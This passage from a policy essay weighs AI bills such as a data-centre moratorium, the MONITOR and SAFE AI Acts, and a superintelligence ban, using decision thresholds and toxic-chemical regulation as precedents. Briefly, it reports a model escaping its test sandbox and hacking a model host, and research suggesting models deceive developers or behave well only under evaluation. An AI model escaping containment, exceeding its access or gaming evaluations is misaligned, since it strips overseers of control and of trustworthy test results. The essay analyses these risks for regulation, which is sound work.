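Sanders had introduced a different temporary restriction in the U.S. Senate in March. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The moratorium would then end, whether or not anyone had learned to control the technology.

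### Approval before release

Other lawmakers would judge each model separately. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing system that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They prefer the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill with one Republican backer. It would require government testing even before a company used a model internally, and would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities.

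| Proposal | Assumption about control | Who would certify a solution |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Unsolved, but perhaps solvable | Scientists and the public, with no stated procedure |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for superintelligence | Unsolvable, or not worth the risk | Nobody, so Congress would have to repeal the ban |
| The same Act, for other advanced AI | Solvable once there are rules | A new federal department |
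| MONITOR Act | Solvable for one model at a time | Independent testers and a regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Solvable if people keep up with the technology | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

Every certifier in the table would have trouble getting evidence. Scientists can't test a superintelligence before one exists, so they would have to rely on theory and on weaker systems. Incidents with weaker systems provide some evidence, much as engine shutdowns did for airliners. The Office of Rep. Lieu cites a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from its *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment for testing, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a more capable system might fail in ways that weaker ones never do, or behave well only while someone is testing it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball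 and Ramakrishnan, 2025) mentions early experimental evidence that models may deceive their developers to avoid losing their original goals, though researchers dispute how much this reveals about ordinary use. A model that did this during an official evaluation would pass by behaving differently under test, as Volkswagen's diesels did.

The sandbox escape also shows a gap in rules that apply only at release, because the model did the damage during a test. The SAFE AI Act covers internal use, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

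Lieu and a fellow representative, Nathaniel Moran, want the law to require a guaranteed way to shut a model down. If developers can't yet guarantee that for their most capable models, this would be a technology-forcing standard, and the only one of these proposals that specifies a result engineers must achieve.

The companies know their models best but have the most to gain from approval. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of campaign groups argued that the government should set the safety standards and that audits should be mandatory and independent. Auditors are hard to keep independent if the developer pays them. A government evaluator avoids that problem, but a president who wants the country's AI industry to stay ahead may put pressure on it.

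### The case against bans and model licences

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) objects that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical discoveries, scientific research, higher productivity and lower costs. This objection is strongest against the pause, which could delay useful systems that pose little danger. It is weaker against a ban on only the systems nobody can control, because people could not count on those systems to deliver the benefits.

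A ban that narrow is difficult to write. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in September that existing models could do both. If a court accepted that claim, the permanent ban would cover the leading models on sale today, leaving little for the temporary pause to cover. Casar has since suggested a shorter bill against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The current bill uses that term once and doesn't define it.

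*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) favors regulating the uses of AI and their effects, including the people and institutions that can prevent harm after the model has produced its answer. It notes that the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code, and that each use carries different risks. A rule for the model itself has to ignore these differences and rely on technical measures, such as the amount of computing used in training, that are poor indicators of any particular harm.

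The case for limiting where AI may be used is persuasive for therapy or hiring, where a regulator can identify the use and the person at risk. It is much less persuasive for loss of control, because a model that breaks out of a test isn't being used for a purpose that anyone could have prohibited.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the few large companies that build the most advanced systems. To show the weakness of regulating individual models, they cite SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, partly because it used more computing on each answer. A rule based on a company's total spending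 on AI research would have covered OpenAI whatever method it used. It could also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

The spending rule has the opposite weakness, because a small company that found a much cheaper method could build a dangerous system without reaching the threshold. Automated AI research makes such a discovery more likely. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, used both kinds of threshold, but a small company with a cheap method could still fall outside it. The bill defined a frontier developer as one that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and then put the biggest spenders into higher tiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

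## Choosing and combining strategies when nobody knows

Each of these bills depends on a guess about whether developers will learn to control their most powerful systems. Legislators can't avoid guessing, but they can work out how likely a solution has to be to justify waiting for one, based on how much damage each kind of wrong guess would do.

### How likely does a solution have to be?

Let s be the chance that engineers solve the problem in time. H is the extra harm if people keep using the technology and no solution comes, minus the good the technology does. B is the benefit people lose if the regulator restricts a technology that engineers would have fixed, minus the harm from accidents that would have happened before the fix.

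Continued use turns out badly with probability 1 − s, so its expected loss is (1 − s)H. A restriction turns out to be unnecessary with probability s, so its expected loss is sB. The regulator should therefore restrict if

s < H/(H + B)

Suppose H is $30 million and B is $10 million. The threshold is then 30/40, or 0.75. If the chance of a solution is 50%, continued use loses $15 million on average and a restriction loses $5 million, so the regulator should restrict. If the values of H and B are reversed, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the regulator should allow continued use even if the chance of a solution is only one in three.

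Two regulators who agree about the engineering can therefore reasonably choose opposite rules because they value the losses differently. Regulators can also choose the same rule without settling a disagreement about the engineering. If H is 30 and B is 10, an optimist who puts s at 0.6 and a pessimist who puts it at 0.1 should both restrict. More research could still help the optimist. Restricting loses 6 on average when s is 0.6, so a study that showed for certain whether the problem can be solved would be worth up to 6.

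Measuring H and B in the same unit is often harder than estimating s. The regulator has to compare deaths with cold rooms or lost convenience, and the people who would die may not be those who benefit.

### The rule changes the odds

The formula treats s as independent of regulation, but regulation can change it. A technology-forcing standard raises s if the expected fine makes research worth the money, and a ban may lower s by taking away the market.

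To choose between a forcing standard and a permanent ban, the regulator needs to know s with the standard in place. Suppose the industry has a 0.6 chance of solving the problem if left alone and a 0.8 chance under the standard. With H at 30 and B at 10, a ban is the better choice if s is 0.6, but the standard is better if s is 0.8.

A temporary ban can be better or worse than a forcing standard, depending on how likely somebody is to solve the problem during the ban. Suppose the regulator lifts the ban when a solution appears, and people then get 8 of the 10 units of benefit because they have missed the early years. The forcing standard has an 80% chance of gaining 10 units and a 20% chance of losing 30, so it is worth 2 units on average. The temporary ban is worth 8 units times the chance that somebody still solves the problem. That is 4 units if the chance is 50%, but only 1.6 if most firms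 give up and the chance falls to 20%. A regulator considering a temporary ban should therefore find out who would pay for the research while the product is off the market.

### When a mistake is permanent

Some mistakes are harder to correct than others. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses decisions such as whether to develop wild land. An owner who preserves the land can still build on it later, but building destroys the wilderness permanently. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

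The same numbers illustrate how much difference this can make. Suppose a year of laboratory tests would reveal whether the problem can be solved, and the delay would reduce the benefit by 2 units. Waiting is then worth 8s, because the regulator will permit the technology only if the tests show that the problem can be solved. Permitting it now is worth 10s − 30(1 − s) if the harm is permanent, but 10s − 3(1 − s) if the regulator could withdraw it after a year, when it had done only 3 units of harm.

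| Situation | Permit now if s is above |
|---|---|
| Nobody will learn anything by waiting | 0.75 |
| Tests will give the answer, and the harm is permanent | 0.94 |
| Tests will give the answer, and the regulator can withdraw permission in time | 0.60 |

When s is 0.8, permitting the technology now is worth 2 and waiting for the tests is worth 6.4. Waiting a year and learning nothing would be worth only 0.4, so the information is worth 6. The delay itself loses 1.6, which leaves a net gain of 4.4. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains how economists' two main measures of option value are related. In this example, quasi-option value is the 6, and the measure used for business investments is the net 4.4, which is the figure the regulator's decision depends on.

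Irreversibility can count against a restriction as well as for it. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when firms buy equipment that they can't use for anything else. The judges in the 1973 car emissions case had this worry about Ford. A law can also be hard to undo, as the Delaney Clause shows.

A ban can also prevent people from learning. If the evidence can come only from ordinary use, a regulator who bans the technology for a year will face the same choice a year later. A small trial may then be the best option. Suppose a year at a tenth of normal use is enough to reveal whether the problem can be solved. If it can, people get 8.2 units of benefit, and if it can't, the trial does 3 units of permanent harm. The trial beats a ban when s is above 0.27 and beats full permission when s is below 0.94. But this calculation assumes that a tenth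 of the use does a tenth of the harm. It wouldn't apply to an AI system that could permanently escape human control the first time it failed.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now and to spend almost without limit on expertise, testing and access to information, so that they can regulate well if necessary. Winter and Bullock argue that building this capacity takes years, that officials are bad at predicting technology, and that early rules tend to stick. The United States passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, for example, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete.

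Building capacity is good advice for almost any value of s, because it helps a government find out which mistake it is about to make. The advice to hold off on strict rules is more doubtful. Winter and Bullock argue for it partly on the grounds that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, which is weak evidence about an unprecedented danger. They accept that strong regulation may become necessary once serious risks are evident, but a government that waits for clear evidence of an irreversible harm may get it too late to prevent the harm. They reply that restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the danger, because research would continue in authoritarian states. If so, a national restriction prevents less harm, and H is smaller.

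### Vinyl chloride: a forcing standard with a fallback

Regulators can also combine rules so that less depends on guessing whether the problem can be solved. In the 1970s OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, did this with vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make PVC plastic. Nobody could identify a safe level of exposure, so the risk was irreducible in the "never zero" sense for as long as people worked with the gas.

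Until 1974 the industry let workers breathe air containing up to 500 parts per million (ppm) of vinyl chloride. The Second Circuit's *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975) recounts how slowly the companies reacted to warnings. Dow Chemical recommended a limit of 50 ppm in 1961, after its scientists found liver abnormalities in animals, but the industry as a whole kept to 500. In January 1974 the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich reported that three men who had worked at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a liver cancer that affects only 20 to 30 Americans a year. The known deaths among vinyl chloride workers soon reached 13.

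OSHA set an emergency limit of 50 ppm in April. Four days later, a laboratory working for the industry reported the same cancer in mice that had breathed 50 ppm. In October OSHA adopted a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours.

The chemical makers' trade association had called any limit below 50 ppm "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*. Industry consultants estimated that immediately shutting down every PVC resin plant could eliminate 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65 to $90 billion of production a year, according to the 1974 trade report *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*. This estimate assumed that the plants would have to close, which was the point in dispute. The industry offered to reach an average of 10 ppm by October 1976. Even OSHA's own consultant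 concluded that PVC plants could not get below 10 to 15 ppm by engineering alone.

The companies sued and lost. The judges said the manufacturers "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". They had some evidence, since Goodrich had cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months. Still, the Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* observed that the court dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply.

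The judges' better argument was that the rule did not depend on engineers finding a way to meet the limit. OSHA required companies to reduce the gas as far as engineering allowed and to give workers respirators wherever the air was still above the limit. Respirators could be heavy and exhausting, and the bulkier ones might make a worker trip, but they worked. Workers could therefore be protected right away, and factories could stay open even if the engineering problem was never solved.

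The main industries fully complied within 18 months, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress. They spent $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the $1 billion that OSHA's consultant had forecast. Most of the improvements were ordinary, such as sealing leaks, better ventilation and automation. But within a year, a company was also selling a new "stripping" process that nobody had foreseen during the rulemaking. It lowered workers' potential exposure and improved the production of PVC resin. The industry lost a little production capacity.

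In the formula, the respirators reduced H. If a fallback cuts H from 30 to 5 while B stays at 10, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.33. The regulator can then sensibly try to force a solution even if one probably won't be found.

The vinyl chloride case doesn't show that regulators can ignore industry warnings. People remember it because the industry's forecasts were so wrong, and we can't learn how often such warnings are justified by looking only at false alarms.

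### "Safe" does not mean free of risk

People who lived near the factories could not wear respirators all their lives. The EPA estimated that the uncontrolled plants caused between less than one and 20 cancers a year among 4.6 million neighbours. The Clean Air Act required a limit with an "ample margin of safety", which seemed to leave two choices for a gas with no known safe level. The EPA could ban all emissions and perhaps close the industry, or require the best available controls and accept the remaining risk. In 1976 it chose the second option, which it expected to cut emissions by 95 percent. It estimated that at most about one cancer a year might remain.

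Environmental groups argued that the law required zero emissions. After one of them sued, the EPA proposed a stricter limit in 1977, with zero emissions as the eventual goal. It took no final action for more than seven years and then withdrew the proposal. A second group challenged the withdrawal, and the D.C. Circuit rejected both sides' positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987).

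Judge Robert Bork, who wrote the opinion, found that "safe" need not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. But the EPA could not treat the best available controls as safe by definition. Its lawyer had admitted that, under that approach, if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 ppm and the lowest level companies could feasibly reach was 99 ppm, the EPA could set the limit at 99.

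The court therefore required two separate decisions. The EPA first had to decide what level of risk was acceptable, considering only health. If no emissions were acceptable, the limit had to be zero. Otherwise, the EPA could then consider cost and technology in deciding how much further to reduce the risk. Under this procedure, an agency can still conclude that a risk is too expensive to remove, but it can't use the expense as evidence that the risk is small.

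Two years later, the EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) set numerical targets for this in regulating benzene, another gas that causes cancer. The EPA imagined a person who spends 70 years, day and night, at the most polluted spot near a plant. It would normally accept a risk of up to about one in 10,000 that this person would get cancer from the pollutant. It would then try to bring the risk below about one in a million for as many people as possible, taking cost into account. The EPA calculated that its decisions on benzene would keep the risk below one in a million for more than 99 percent of people within 50 kilometres of the plants.

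One group of chemical plants shows how the second decision works. State rules had already cut their benzene emissions by at least 98 percent. The cancer risk at the most polluted spot was two in 100,000, and the EPA expected the remaining emissions to cause one cancer nationwide every 300 years. More controls would have cost about $200,000 a year, or $60 million per cancer even if they had prevented every case, and the EPA decided not to require them.

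### The two-step law of 1990

Arguments over whether the law required zero emissions had helped to make the EPA very slow to regulate toxic air pollutants. In 1990 Congress told the agency to begin with what factories could already do and to consider the remaining risk later. The statute, as published by govinfo, the US government's online document archive, has two steps:

1. The EPA sets a best-available-technology standard, based on the best 12 percent of existing plants and, for new plants, on the best-controlled similar one. The agency has to review these limits at least every eight years, in case better controls have appeared.
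2. Within eight years of the first standard, the EPA examines the residual risk. If the most exposed person still has a cancer risk of one in a million or more, it must set a standard that provides an ample margin of safety, under the approach in the benzene rule.

The first step reduces pollution without anyone having to agree on what is safe. The second can force industry to develop new technology, because a plant that already uses the best controls may still be too dangerous. The EPA can give an existing plant up to two years to install new equipment, but only if people are protected from imminent danger in the meantime.

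In practice the second step has often changed nothing. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, when the EPA reviewed the synthetic chemical industry in 2006, it found that nobody's lifetime risk was above 100 in a million, which it regards as "presumptively acceptable", and kept the existing limits. That threshold is the upper end of the EPA's range, 100 times the level it aims for. Another review (EPA, 2008) also led to no further controls. These results may mean that the first step worked well, or that the agency was reluctant to demand more.

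The regulation of ethylene oxide, a gas that companies use to sterilise medical equipment, shows a weakness in the timetable. The EPA reviewed the sterilisation plants in 2006 and found the remaining risk acceptable. In 2016, its scientists concluded that the gas was about 60 times more likely to cause cancer than the agency had assumed. After a second review, the EPA adopted stricter limits in 2024, which it expected to cut emissions by 90 percent. But in July 2025 the Trump administration gave 41 plants two more years to comply, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026), and in March 2026 the EPA proposed to withdraw the limits based on the second review.

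*EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers* (Vargas, 2026) explains that the EPA now believes it has no power to review the risk a second time, because the law orders repeated reviews of technology but mentions only one of risk. The EPA also thinks the newer cancer estimate may be up to five times too high. Even then, ethylene oxide would be about 12 times as dangerous as the agency believed in 2006. The EPA also objects that strict limits could close plants that hospitals depend on for sterile equipment. Possible closures are a good reason to consider when the limits should take effect, but not to forbid the agency from ever reviewing the risk again.

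If the EPA reads the law correctly, Congress designed it so that the agency keeps learning about pollution controls but stops learning about the pollutant. A regulator who copies the two-step design should schedule repeated reviews of both.

### Deadlines, tests and expiry dates

The regulator could also ban the gas heater from closed rooms now and require a better valve in five years. This is an *interim limit with a forcing deadline*, like the vinyl chloride rule. It protects people while engineers work on the valve, but firms may still doubt that the regulator will enforce the deadline. The interim limit may even add to their doubts, because it already prevents most of the harm, which reduces the pressure on politicians to act.

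The regulator could instead drop the deadline and let people use a heater in closed rooms once its maker has shown that the valve sticks less than once in 100,000 uses. A *permission that widens with evidence*, like the one for twin-engine airliners, doesn't require the regulator to threaten to close factories, because the restriction stays if firms do nothing. A firm that succeeds can sell heaters for closed rooms, and the first to succeed has that market to itself until its rivals catch up. This works poorly if the restricted use is worth too little to pay for the research, or if the tests themselves could cause a disaster.

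A third possibility is a *restriction that expires unless renewed*. It makes legislators look at the evidence again, which might have ended the supersonic ban decades earlier. But the expiry date doesn't depend on engineering progress, so the restriction may expire while the valve is as bad as ever, and the industry can end it just by blocking the renewal vote.

Whether a restriction should have an expiry date depends on H and B. Suppose there is an even chance that engineers have solved the problem by that date, and a one in five chance that political deadlock prevents a vote. If H is 30 and B is 10, a restriction that expires if there is a deadlock causes an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 30, or 3. One that stays in force causes an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 10, or 1. In this case, it is better to require a review and keep the restriction in force until a vote lifts it. If H is 10 and B is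 30, the restriction should expire.

### An example: drug doses from a chatbot

The same method can help with a language model that gives medical advice. *All the numbers in this example are assumptions, chosen to show the steps.*

Suppose people in one country ask a chatbot ten million questions a year about drug doses. It gives a dangerously wrong answer to one question in 1,000, and one in 50 of those answers leads to a serious injury, which makes 200 injuries a year. Its good answers prevent 80 injuries a year among people who would otherwise have guessed, so the chatbot causes 120 more injuries than it prevents. If developers could reduce dangerous answers to one in 10,000, it would cause 20 injuries a year and still prevent 80, leaving 60 fewer injuries than if there were no chatbot.

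The regulator is planning for ten years and expects a solution after two years or not at all. One option is to limit the chatbot for now to simple questions answerable from a medicine's official leaflet, and to make it send people to a pharmacist for everything else. Suppose the limited chatbot prevents 40 injuries a year and causes 20. The table shows net injuries prevented over the ten years.

| Rule | Solved after two years | Never solved |
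|---|---|---|
| Allow all dose questions for ten years | 240 | −1,200 |
| Allow all, but ban after two years if unsolved | 240 | −240 |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 |
| Ban until a model passes a test | 480 | 0 |
| Allow simple questions until a model passes | 520 | 200 |

If the regulator allows all dose questions and never withdraws permission, H is 1,200 and B is 240, so this is better than a permanent ban only if a solution is at least 83 percent likely. If the regulator will really ban the chatbot after two years without a solution, H falls to 240 and the threshold to 50 percent. The choice therefore depends as much on whether the regulator is willing to enforce the deadline as on the engineering.

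Allowing simple questions gives the best result in both columns, so with these numbers the regulator doesn't need to estimate s. It also gives developers real questions to learn from and a larger market to aim for. But this assumes the limited chatbot does more good than harm. If it prevented only 10 injuries a year and still caused 20, a ban until a model passed the test would be better, unless the ban made a solution less likely.

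The test could be fairly cheap. By the same arithmetic as for the heater's valve, 30,000 answers without a dangerous error would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of such errors is below one in 10,000. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer, checking them all would take 1,000 hours. The developer could pay for this work and an independent body could organise it. But a test that allows no errors would fail a model about a quarter of the time even if only one in 100,000 of its answers were dangerous, which is ten times better than required. A longer test that allowed a few errors would be fairer. The regulator would also need to set a minimum share of questions that the model must answer, and repeat the test after major updates.

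The result is most sensitive to how often a dangerous answer leads to an injury, which has little to do with the technology. If only one in 200 did, because most people check with a pharmacist or read the packet, today's chatbot would cause 50 injuries a year and prevent 80, and it would be worth allowing even if nobody ever made it more accurate. The regulator should find out what people do with the chatbot's answers before trying to predict whether developers can fix the model.
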